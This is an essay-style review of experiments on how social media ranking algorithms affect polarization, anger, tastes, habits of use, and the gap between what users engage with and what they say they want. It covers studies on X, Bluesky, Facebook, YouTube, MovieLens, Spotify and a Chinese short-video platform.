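When researchers swap one whole feed for another, some of the effects may cancel out. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that instead kept X's ranking and changed how much of one kind of post people saw. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the study, using a browser extension that rearranged their "For you" feed as it loaded. A large language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. Before the intervention, about one in ten of the posts participants saw met this standard.

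The study lasted ten days, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. It then moved flagged posts far down the feed for some participants, who saw 91% fewer of them than their control group, and inserted more flagged posts for others, who saw 23% more than their control group. At the end, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so neither result would be very secure alone, but it is harder to attribute opposite effects from opposite treatments to chance.

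In short surveys inside the feed, participants also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts, and about 5 points more when they saw more. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2023), an audit of Twitter's algorithm, similarly found that users reported anger or sadness at the political tweets it recommended. When Piccardi and colleagues later asked participants about the week as a whole, they found no significant difference in emotions, so the effect on mood was probably brief.

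This experiment connects a type of content to a change in feeling, but it does not establish whether engagement ranking causes people to see that content. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. An engagement-ranked feed might therefore promote hostile posts only because it promotes political posts in general.

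An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders supply their own feeds, is more informative on this point because the researchers wrote the ranking rules themselves. William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues recruited 2,000 active users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and gave each one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another was chronological, and the third used "diversified extremity" ranking, which limits the reach of the few extreme users who post the most. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement-ranked feed had more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it.

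Accounts differ on how much the third feed's ranking depended on the content of posts. In Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, Brady says the team made no top-down decision about content and only evened out whose voices people heard. But Northwestern University says the ranking also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely. Someone has to define "toxic" and "constructive" before software can rank posts this way. Users of this feed saw less toxic and outraged material than users of the engagement-ranked feed, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more.

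The clearest psychological changes on Bluesky were in what users believed about one another. People with the engagement-ranked feed came to think their network was more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. They did not post, like or share differently from the other groups. Bluesky's users lean left, so the same feeds might have had different effects on a more politically mixed network.

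Experiments lasting ten days or eight weeks may be too short for the novelty of a new feed to wear off. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings for up to six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Three of the designs came from a competition and two were their own. A browser extension applied the rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. The sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week, including a control group that saw the platforms' normal ranking. One design moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another did the same but also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would find valuable, and a fourth replaced them with posts that contradicted political stereotypes. The last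 added news from 95 credible and ideologically varied outlets.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feeling-thermometer ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Two of the rankings had significant effects individually. One added news (0.044), and the other promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones (0.042). The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by a fraction of a minute a day, while time on X rose by about as much.

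Stray and colleagues describe their result as similar to the 2.1 degrees in the earlier X experiment, but the two figures measure slightly different things. The earlier figure covers only warmth toward the opposing party, while the 1.5-degree change is in the gap between the parties, and part of it came from people feeling cooler toward their own side. That may still count as less polarization, but few people would call it an increase in goodwill. The newer study also had ten primary outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between groups.

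The changed feeds slightly lowered participants' ratings of their experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the designs that added news or challenged stereotypes. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that these designs may have removed political posts that people valued. The designers of these feeds set out to alter attitudes, which most platforms would deny doing, and Stray and colleagues acknowledge that this raises serious ethical and political questions. The designers' good intentions don't make the resulting attitudes any more the user's own, though the participants in this case had agreed to take part in an experiment on their feeds.

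### A single sitting with slanted videos

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether video recommendations radicalize people quickly, as they are reputed to do. They built a site that resembled YouTube and used recommendations collected from YouTube itself. Their four experiments, with 8,883 participants in total, concerned gun control and the minimum wage.

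In the first three experiments, people answered questions about their views and came back a week later to watch videos. After each video the site offered four more, and the participant chose one. For some people, three of the four shared the political slant of the video they had just watched, and for others the split was two and two. After watching up to five videos, they answered the questions again. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory by assigning people to a sequence of videos that either became steadily more extreme or stayed at the same level.

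The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but Liu and colleagues found no detectable effect on polarization. The choice of opening video did affect the opinions of political moderates, so the method could detect some persuasion. Because sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, the result is strong evidence that one evening on YouTube doesn't turn ordinary viewers into extremists, but weak evidence about whether several years might. The researchers also say they cannot rule out effects on small groups of vulnerable people.

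Brief exposure has measurable effects in some settings. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an online experiment in which 1,000 Americans stated their beliefs on six topics, read feeds of just three short posts and stated their beliefs again. Posts that the reader's own political side had approved of led to more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other selection. Participants also rated these feeds as more insightful. The setting was artificial, and people may answer differently a minute after reading a post than they would a month later. But the ratings are a reason to be cautious about relying on users' approval to judge a feed.

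### What an average says about one person

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations is small. If everyone's political views moved by that amount, a person who started at the median would end up at about the 55th percentile of the original distribution. A shift of 0.027 would take her to the 51st.

Across a population, the same shift can matter because many people are near the point where they would change sides. Suppose a country is evenly divided on whether to send weapons abroad, and opinion follows a bell curve. If every voter moves 0.12 standard deviations in the same direction, about 5% of them change sides, even though their opinions have moved only slightly, and the tie becomes a 55 to 45 majority.

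Applying the X result to the whole country in this way would be a mistake. The philosopher Belén Laspra, another of the experts in Science Media Centre Spain, notes that about 21% of American adults, or 54 to 55 million people, say they use X. But the 0.12 effect comes from active users who had chosen the chronological feed, a quarter of the sample. Nobody knows how first switching on the algorithm affected the other three quarters. The experiment also found no change in which party people supported.

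*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, argues that the small effect in its experiment matters partly because a platform would get larger ones. A platform could change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Less polarized users would pass on less polarizing material, and journalists and politicians would adapt their posts to the new ranking. These forecasts are reasonable, but an experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand scattered people cannot test them. The paper's argument about duration is stronger. One-off treatments, such as watching an advertisement or having a conversation, reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 degrees, but the effect wears off, whereas a platform can leave a new ranking in place indefinitely.

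These experiments don't identify the people whose views a feed changed. An average shift of 0.12 standard deviations among 1,000 people could mean that everyone moved by 0.12, that 100 people moved by 1.2 and the rest didn't move, or that 560 people moved one standard deviation to the right and 440 moved one to the left. Researchers can sometimes narrow the possibilities, since movement in both directions would spread opinions out, and the results for Democrats and Republicans suggest that the shift on X was uneven. They still can't tell whether the algorithm changed a particular participant's mind, because they observed her under only one feed during those seven weeks, and her opinion of Zelensky might have worsened anyway.

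An average effect of zero does not show how individuals were affected. In the Facebook experiments, a chronological feed could have made some people more hostile and others less so, in roughly equal numbers.

Even if researchers could identify whose views changed, and by how much, they would not know whether the new views were autonomous. Two men might both become slightly more sceptical of military aid to Ukraine, one after reading a careful thread about its cost and checking the figures, the other after seeing thirty clips that mock Zelensky and absorbing their tone without much thought. They would give the same answers to a survey. The size of a change doesn't show whether it was autonomous either, because a good argument can cause a large change and a trick can cause a tiny one.

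When Piccardi and colleagues asked participants in their field experiment whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. People's feelings toward the other party can therefore shift without their knowing that someone has altered their feed. This finding bears on how their attitudes formed, so it matters for the history test, but to apply that test researchers would have to tell people about the change and ask whether they object. Some might object to the hidden insertion of hostile posts but be content with their removal.

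### Views that outlast the feed

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the algorithm's effects on attitudes last after it is switched off, at least in part because people keep following the accounts they found. If attitudes had reverted immediately, it would be natural to think of the algorithm's influence as pressure, which works only while someone applies it. Lasting effects can sound more sinister, as though the feed had changed something in the users themselves.

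But people also keep what they learn. Someone who reads in a newspaper that her council is closing the library still knows it after she cancels her subscription. A student who meets a persuasive economist at university may go on reading him for decades, and her opinions are no less her own because she would never have heard of him otherwise. If a conservative user of X finds a writer through "For you", thinks about what he says and decides to follow him, one would expect her new views to persist, as they do in ordinary learning.

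The effects of manipulation can last as long as those of legitimate persuasion. A person may still believe a false rumour after its source has gone, particularly if they now follow several accounts that repeat it. A quick return to old views would not show that the influence was improper either. The anger in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment seems to have faded within days, but anger at an accurate report of an injustice might fade just as quickly.

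Other evidence could distinguish the two better than persistence does. Researchers could give all participants the same well-sourced facts about Ukraine, including facts the feed had tended to leave out, and see whose views changed. They could also show people what the algorithm had promoted and demoted in their own feeds, then ask whether they still stood by their opinions and wanted to keep the accounts they had followed. A person who kept her view after looking at the evidence would have a better claim to call it her own than one who kept it only because she never saw an opposing argument.

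Users decide for themselves which accounts to follow, which complicates the question of autonomy. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people may respond more to the accounts they follow because these reflect their preferences and behaviour. But users choose from what the feed shows them, which on X in 2023 meant more activists and far fewer news organizations.

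## Experiments on tastes and habits

A podcast app that moves a history programme to the top of its home screen will probably get more people to play it, but play counts can't show whether those people come to like history more. In the years before 2025, researchers ran experiments on television, jokes, films and podcasts that help to separate effects on what people encounter from effects on what they like. Others studied how habits of use build up.

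### Ratings that follow the number on the screen

Some recommender systems display a predicted rating, such as four stars out of five, before a person has tried the item. Gediminas Adomavicius of the University of Minnesota and his colleagues ran three laboratory experiments to test whether seeing this number affects people's own ratings, and published the results in 2013 as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* In two of the experiments, people rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and their ratings moved towards the rating the system had displayed. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen.

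In a follow-up with jokes, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, looked for ways of displaying a rating that would weaken the pull. Their measure was rating drift:

rating drift = rating the person gives − rating the system predicted

Some recommendations were left unaltered for comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system really predicts 3 stars for a joke. People who see that prediction give the joke 3.1 on average, and people who see an inflated 4 give it 3.6. The averages are 0.1 and 0.6 stars above the real prediction, so the inflation accounts for half a star.

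The prediction's effect on ratings is hard to attribute to useful information, because someone who has just read a joke doesn't need a computer's opinion of it. She may have laughed more because she expected to, or she may have found the joke as funny as anyone else did and used the prediction to decide how many stars "quite funny" deserves. Only the first is a change in enjoyment, and neither shows that she will like such jokes next week. Work on displays can help distinguish the two explanations. If the same prediction has less effect when the screen presents it differently, part of the drift probably comes from how people use the scale.

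Either way, the ratings go back into the system as data about what people like. If a recommender displays too high a score, the ratings people then give will partly confirm the error. But social feeds usually show like and view counts rather than predicted ratings. These counts might also act as anchors, but testing that would require a separate experiment.

### What people expect of films they haven't seen

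A recommendation can make someone aware of a film, and it can also change how good she expects the film to be. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021), in *The Value of Recommender Systems*, planned a field experiment to measure these effects separately on MovieLens, a film-recommendation site that academics use for research. They randomized which films on each user's list were recommended, rather than which users received recommendations, so that they could compare the same person's responses to recommended and unrecommended films.

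They also asked users about films before they watched them. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes a later public release of this kind of data. Users say whether they have seen a film. Those who have seen it give their rating and the date, while the others predict the rating they would give and say how certain they are. The site also logs the questions that people ignore, so researchers can check whether those who answer are unusual.

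*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) found that recommendations changed what people believed about films they had not seen. Someone who now expects to give a Korean thriller four stars instead of three has learned something about the film, or thinks she has, but her taste for thrillers may not have changed. In that case the recommender has acted like a film critic she trusts, and if its advice was bad, it has misled her only about that film. Watching the film should correct the mistake, but the anchoring experiments give reason to doubt that it always will.

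*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), by David Holtz and colleagues, describes a Spotify experiment that measured listening rather than beliefs. The experiment used a shelf called "Podcasts to try", which stayed in the second slot of the app's home section throughout. The researchers compared how many podcasts two groups of users streamed and how varied each person's listening was. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* cites the experiment as one of those in which personalization substantially increased use, and as evidence that the effect on variety depends on how engineers design the recommender.

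Holtz and colleagues also broke the streams down by the part of the app in which they began. If two groups differ only in what they play from the shelf, the shelf has changed what they encounter and perhaps nothing else. A difference in what they play from other parts of the app would suggest that the shelf's influence has spread. But even that may not reflect a change in taste, because a listener who returns to a programme she found on the shelf may simply have learned that it exists.

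### A sleep reminder that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences* (2026) reports a more recent experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, where the feed offers a typical user about 400 videos a day. In spring 2022 the company had 28 celebrities record short, friendly clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, it raised the clips' ranking score between 1 and 5 a.m., and stopped doing so for each user once one of the clips had appeared in their feed.

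The researchers analysed 200,000 users, half of them from the group with the boost. About 18% of that group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. During the week of the campaign, the group with the boost spent 14.75% *more* time on the app at night than the control group, and 2.18% more time on it overall. These averages include many people who never received a reminder. The researchers estimate that night use rose by 93% among those who received one because of the boost. They acknowledge that the effects look unusually large for such a small change, and it would be good for another team to reproduce them.

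The effects also outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

The researchers' explanation is "forced exploration". If the system predicts that someone has little interest in celebrities, it rarely shows her celebrity videos, so it collects little data that could correct the prediction. The campaign showed such people the videos anyway, some responded well, and the system updated its estimates of their interests. As evidence, the researchers show that the mix of recommendations changed across 38 categories and stayed changed. Categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos in fans' feeds gained the most. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video ranking does not control, did not change.

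The researchers reject habit formation as an explanation because habit should lead people to repeat what they already watched, whereas the mix of videos changed. This argument overlooks habits about when people use the app. A person can get into the habit of using it at two in the morning without any attachment to a particular kind of video, and if people watch different things at night, more night use would change the mix by itself. The lasting effect was much stronger at night than overall. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos in recommendations rose by 3.9%, but the share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6%, which is odd if the system had mainly learned that people liked celebrities. The researchers report that the share of celebrity videos grew most among users who had previously seen a moderate number of them, as their theory predicts, but the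 differences between those users and the heaviest viewers were not statistically significant.

Habit and exploration could both have contributed. A platform could test this by preventing the recommender from learning from the campaign for a random half of the participants. If their night use stayed high anyway, exploration could not be the whole explanation.

If the researchers are right, these users already had a taste that the feed was failing to serve, which would make this discovery rather than a change in preferences. But the data can't rule out that users acquired the taste during the campaign. The researchers also didn't measure whether users were better off, and a person who sleeps an hour less because her feed suits her better might have mixed feelings about the change.

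### How today's use raises tomorrow's

To study habit directly, researchers need to change how much people use an app for a while, then measure their use after the intervention ends. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song did this in *Digital Addiction* (2021), with about 2,000 American adults between March and July 2020. An app on participants' Android phones recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. That time averaged 153 minutes a day at the start.

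Their model treats habit as a stock that builds up with use and fades with time:

next period's stock = ρ × (this period's stock + this period's use)

Each period lasts three weeks, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction that carries over to the next. A larger stock makes a person want to use the apps more, so each additional minute of stock adds λ minutes to her daily use.

For three weeks, a random quarter of participants received $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use of the apps. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the next three weeks, 12 minutes less. With the payments over, the difference had to come from what the paid group had done earlier.

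Allcott and colleagues estimate ρ at about 0.3 and λ at about 1.15. Cutting use by 56 minutes a day therefore lowers the stock by about 17 minutes (0.3 × 56) and use in the next period by about 19 minutes (1.15 × 17). In the period after that, the stock is about 11 minutes lower (0.3 × (17 + 19)) and use is about 12 minutes lower. These figures match the results, but this does not test the formula, because the researchers calculated both parameters from those results.

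Habit in this sense need not be bad. Someone who gets to know the regulars in an online gardening group will want to return more often, and may be glad of it. Allcott and colleagues say the persistence they found could reflect learning or friendships that lapse when people neglect them, as well as automatic responses to cues.

### Separating habit from lack of self-control

Economists say a person has a self-control problem when she uses something more than she would have chosen in advance. This is different from habit. A man who eats too many biscuits at every office meeting, but doesn't want one in between, has a self-control problem without a habit. If he looks forward to a drama serial more with each episode and is happy to, he has only a habit.

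Allcott and colleagues measured self-control with a separate random assignment. They gave 60% of participants a feature for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people could not immediately override a limit they had reached. Participants received no payment for using the feature. People have no reason to restrict themselves if they expect to do tomorrow what they now think best, so those who set limits must expect to be tempted.

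Of the people who had the feature, 89% set a limit tight enough to restrict their use at some point, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks of the experiment. The feature reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. When the researchers offered to buy back three weeks of access to the feature, participants wanted an average of $4.20.

The 16% figure understates the role of self-control if the apps are also habit-forming, because giving in today makes them more tempting later. When Allcott and colleagues included both self-control and habit in their model, they estimated that without self-control problems people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, a reduction of 31%. About half of that reduction comes from habit amplifying temptation. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song 2026), a policy paper based on the same data, reports that the effect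 varies widely, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 for 13%.

The model predicts that the effect of limits should grow over time as the habit weakens, but it shrank slightly. The researchers suggest that motivation may have faded, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. Unlike the 22-minute figure, the 31% figure depends on the model. Participants had answered an advertisement on Facebook or Instagram, and the surveys guided them through setting their limits, so simply adding the feature to everyone's phone would probably have had a smaller effect.

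The experiment also tested whether people take habit into account. Participants due to receive the payments learned of them three weeks in advance, so they could have made the task easier by cutting down early. They did so by only about 12% as much as the model predicts for someone who takes full account of habit. Yet they knew how habits work, because when asked to forecast their use after the payments ended, they correctly expected it to stay lower.

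### Ranking, apps and phones

These results do not show that engagement ranking creates the habit. The tracking app recorded which app was open but not what was on the screen. Time spent reading a sister's messages on Instagram counted the same as time spent watching strangers' videos, and the tracked apps included web browsers, which usually have no feed. All participants had the platforms' usual ranking. A chronological feed, notifications or boredom during the pandemic might have produced the same pattern.

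The results suggest that the temptation extends beyond social media. About half of the time saved by the limits went to other apps on the same phone, which people had been less likely to limit. The payments caused no detectable switch of this kind, and the researchers don't know why.

Platforms have also changed since 2020. Allcott and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that short-video feeds have become far more popular and that researchers need to learn which features are addictive and which are merely engaging. They call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it, and engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more time. Both kinds increase use, so researchers can't distinguish them from a platform's engagement figures.

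To apply this test to ranking, researchers could randomly assign people to an engagement-ranked or a chronological feed on the same app, offer everyone time limits, and see which group sets tighter ones. To test for habit, they could pay some people in each group to cut down and compare how quickly use recovered after the payments ended. The experiment on X found that switching on the algorithm increased engagement, but it did not include time limits or payments for cutting down.

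### When a preference has really shifted

A study can show that a feed has changed people's tastes, and not only their options or what they know about them, only if it meets three conditions. The new preference must last after the feed is gone. It must hold when people have full information about what they are choosing. And the change in preference must be larger than in a comparison group over the same period, because tastes also change with age, fashion and the time of year.

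| Experiment | Lasts without the feed | Holds under full information | Exceeds a comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television and joke ratings | Not shown by ratings given straight after viewing | In part, since people had just seen the item | Yes, for ratings |
| MovieLens films | Not shown by beliefs about unseen films | No, since the effect was on what people believed | Yes, for beliefs |
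| Spotify podcasts | Not shown by listening alone | Not shown by listening alone | Yes, for listening |
| Sleep reminders | Use stayed higher after the boost, but so did the changes to the feed | Not tested | Yes, for use |
| Payments to use six apps less | Lower use outlasted the payments, but the apps remained | Not tested | Yes, for use |

All five experiments have a comparison group, but none meets all three conditions. The most common problem is that the effect could have lasted because of something other than a change in the person. On the Chinese platform, the recommender had changed its selections, and on X, people kept following the accounts they had found. In either case, users could behave differently for months even if their preferences had not changed.

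The habit that Allcott and colleagues measured would probably fail the condition about lasting. In their model, habit accounts for about 75 of the 153 minutes of daily use. The formula implies that after three weeks entirely off the apps, habit would add only about 22 minutes to a person's daily use, and after six weeks about 7. This extrapolates well beyond the reductions people actually made, but it suggests that the desire fades unless continued use renews it.

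Full information is hard to provide because people can't tell from a film's plot how much they will enjoy it, and watching it may change their taste. Researchers can at least make sure that both groups have sampled the same items and know whether anyone has altered a rating.

Time between sessions is easier to arrange, but follow-ups remain short. In a preliminary news experiment in 2025, Kasangu, Starke and Trattner asked 166 people about their preferences, waited 48 hours, and then compared articles close to those preferences with articles further from them. The wait came before the personalized feed, so they would have needed another session some time after the feed to find out whether it had left a lasting taste.

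Meeting all three conditions would not rule out discovery, because the man who found chess through his feed could meet them all even if the game had always suited him.

It would help to measure enjoyment from the beginning. Researchers could show everyone the same few chess videos, ask how much they liked them, and then randomly give half of them a feed with plenty of chess. A month after that feed ended, both groups would watch and rate some new chess videos. If the groups gave similar ratings at the start and only the one with the chess feed enjoyed the game more at the end, it would be harder to say that the feed had merely introduced them to it. Someone could still argue that the liking was there from the start and took twenty videos to emerge, and ratings could not rule that out.

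## What users watch compared with what they say they want

An engagement-ranked feed can predict behaviour correctly and still show people things they would rather not see, whether or not it has changed their tastes. To find out how common this is, researchers have to compare what people do with what they say they want.

### Ten posts from each feed

The fullest comparison comes from Twitter (now X) in February 2023. Smitha Milli and her colleagues recruited 806 American users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The participants followed at least 50 accounts and visited the site at least a few times a week. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed while hiding the page so they couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the first ten tweets from the person's chronological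 feed. They left out advertisements.

Participants then went through the tweets from both feeds, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own. If they considered it political, they also placed it on a scale from far left to far right, said whether the author was hostile to the other side, and said whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them similar tweets.

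The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations. A positive number means more of the outcome in the engagement-ranked feed.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 |
| The same, political tweets only | 0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | 0.12 |
| Hostility to the other side | 0.24 |
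| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | 0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | 0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Anger appeared in 62% of the political tweets in the engagement-ranked feeds, compared with 52% in the chronological ones. Hostility to the other side appeared in 46% and 38%, respectively.

Overall, Twitter users liked the tweets chosen by the engagement-ranking algorithm slightly better than those they would have seen without it, but they liked the algorithm's political choices less than the political tweets they would otherwise have seen. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-ranked feed. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm satisfies the preferences users reveal through their behavior but not the ones they state, particularly in politics.

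That conclusion goes a little beyond the data, because the researchers did not record whether participants engaged with the political tweets they said they didn't want, and Twitter's figures on time spent cover the whole feed. Perhaps people did stop to read those tweets. But the algorithm relies heavily on what similar users did, so it may instead have overestimated how much these users would respond. In that case, their behaviour would match their answers, and the algorithm's prediction would be wrong.

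The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Answering many questions about twenty tweets is tiring and quite unlike scrolling, though the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks.

### A feed built from the answers

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed for each person. They gave a tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets and broke ties at random. This feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked one.

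Nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The drop in hostility came mainly from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the opposing side remained about as common. The new feed made no detectable difference to how readers felt about either side, compared with the engagement-ranked feed. Ranking by stated preference might therefore produce a calmer feed in which people see fewer views they disagree with.

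This part of the study was exploratory, and the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected by the engagement algorithm. A user who would welcome polite tweets from her opponents may not have had any in her twenty. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and users did not see more from their own side. Many users were apparently indifferent between hostile tweets and milder ones.

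People's preference for their own side is a problem for the idea that engagement reflects their prejudices and surveys reflect their better judgement. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook in which ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preference showed them less. On Twitter, with groups defined by party, they found the opposite. They suggest that favouring one's own party may be partly deliberate. If so, reflection will not remove it. Others may dislike the stated preference of a person who has thought about the matter and still wants to read only her own side, but that preference could well be autonomous.

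### Replying to what one dislikes

The more recent *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) fills part of the gap in the Twitter audit by recording what participants themselves did. In September and October 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition, caring for others and personal achievement. They used a language model to score posts for the same values, then calculated how closely the users' values matched those in the posts, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

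Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30). But among those posts, the algorithm tended to promote ones that expressed values the user ranked lower (−0.15). This mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

The researchers also tracked people's engagement for 24 hours. The posts people liked or reposted matched their values (0.22 to 0.41), but the posts they replied to did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but in 2023 X gave them far more weight than likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats argue with posts they object to and that the algorithm then shows them more of these posts. They have not tested this experimentally, and their engagement data consist of 961 actions by 149 people.

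If they are right, much of the mismatch doesn't come from users acting against their values. When a woman's concern for refugees leads her to reply to a post mocking them, she is acting on her values, and the platform is wrong to treat her reply as a sign that she wants more such posts. Her case differs from that of a man who reads celebrity gossip every night and wishes he didn't, but a system that ranks by engagement may treat the two alike.

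### What toxic posts are worth to the people who read them

People often complain about hostile posts but read them anyway, which makes these posts a useful test of the difference between attention and value. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025), 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube installed a browser extension that recorded what they saw and did on their computers. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments from a random group of them without notice. Text counted as toxic if a classifier predicted that at least three in ten people would call it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. The extension hid about 7% of the content the platforms would have shown this group.

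Over the next six weeks, people with the filter spent 9% less time on Facebook and 7% less on YouTube. Some of that time went to other sites such as Reddit. Their time on Twitter did not clearly change. They clicked to open comments 24% less often on Facebook and 13% less often on Twitter, but the researchers found no strong evidence that likes and other public reactions changed. So toxic posts seem to hold people's attention mainly in ways that their friends can't see.

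Users' appetite for toxic posts doesn't depend entirely on ranking. Kalra (2025) ran an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok, in which some received randomly chosen posts instead of ranked ones. Those users saw 27% less toxic content and used the platform 35% less, but they shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw.

A simple revealed-preference view implies that people who used the filtered sites less must have liked them less, so the filter made them worse off. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this inference in a separate survey experiment with 4,120 Americans. Each person copied out two posts as practice for a paid job transcribing 100 posts. For the second post, some people got a sentence expressing hatred of Black people, while others got the same sentence about Mondays. Of two other groups, one got an insult containing a swear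 word and the other got a polite version of it.

The researchers recorded whether people clicked to read the comments, though clicking earned them no money. They then asked each person the lowest pay they would accept for the full job. The lowest bidder would get the job at the second-lowest price, so nobody had a reason to exaggerate. If engagement were a good guide to welfare, people should have been willing to work for less after seeing the kind of post that drew more clicks.

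| Version of the post | Change in clicks on comments | Change in pay requested | Entertainment rating (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful instead of neutral | +9.4 percentage points | +$0.62 | 23.9, against 35.2 |
| Swearing instead of polite | +2.8 points (not significant) | +$0.03 (not significant) | 38.9, against 33.8 |

The hateful post drew more clicks, but people wanted about 62 cents more to read others like it, on an average bid of about $13.60. The study uses this difference as its estimate of the cost to readers. The standard error implies a range of roughly 3 cents to $1.21, and the effect is not statistically significant among people who passed every comprehension check or when the pilot study is excluded. Typing out hateful sentences may also be more unpleasant than scrolling past them.

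The field experiment did not show that users were better off with the filter. They reported no difference in well-being and did not place a significantly different value on another month with the extension. Only about half of them answered these questions, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect. In the abstract of their May 2026 revision, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues no longer state that engagement and welfare can diverge.

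Newer evidence suggests that filtering out toxic posts can harm users. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues hid toxic posts from some of 664 Facebook, X and Reddit users for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations in the filtered group, while hiding a similar share of harmless posts had no such effect. Loneliness rose too. The researchers think this happened because users lost track of what their friends and political allies were arguing about. Most of the hidden political posts with an identifiable side came from the user's own side.

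Someone who says she would rather not see hostile posts may be wrong about how she would feel without them. That makes her answer weaker evidence of what is good for her, but it may still accurately describe what she wants, because people can want things that make them lonelier.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Suppose a woman opens an app to answer a message and sees a feed. With one version, she looks at two items, each worth 0.2 more to her than what she would otherwise be doing, and then leaves. With another, she stays for ten items, each worth 0.1 less.

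| | Items viewed | Net value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Feed 2 | 10 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

Feed 2 draws five times as much engagement, but the user ends up worse off than if she had closed the app immediately. A platform that selects feeds by the number of items viewed would choose Feed 2, even if everyone at the company wanted her to be happy.

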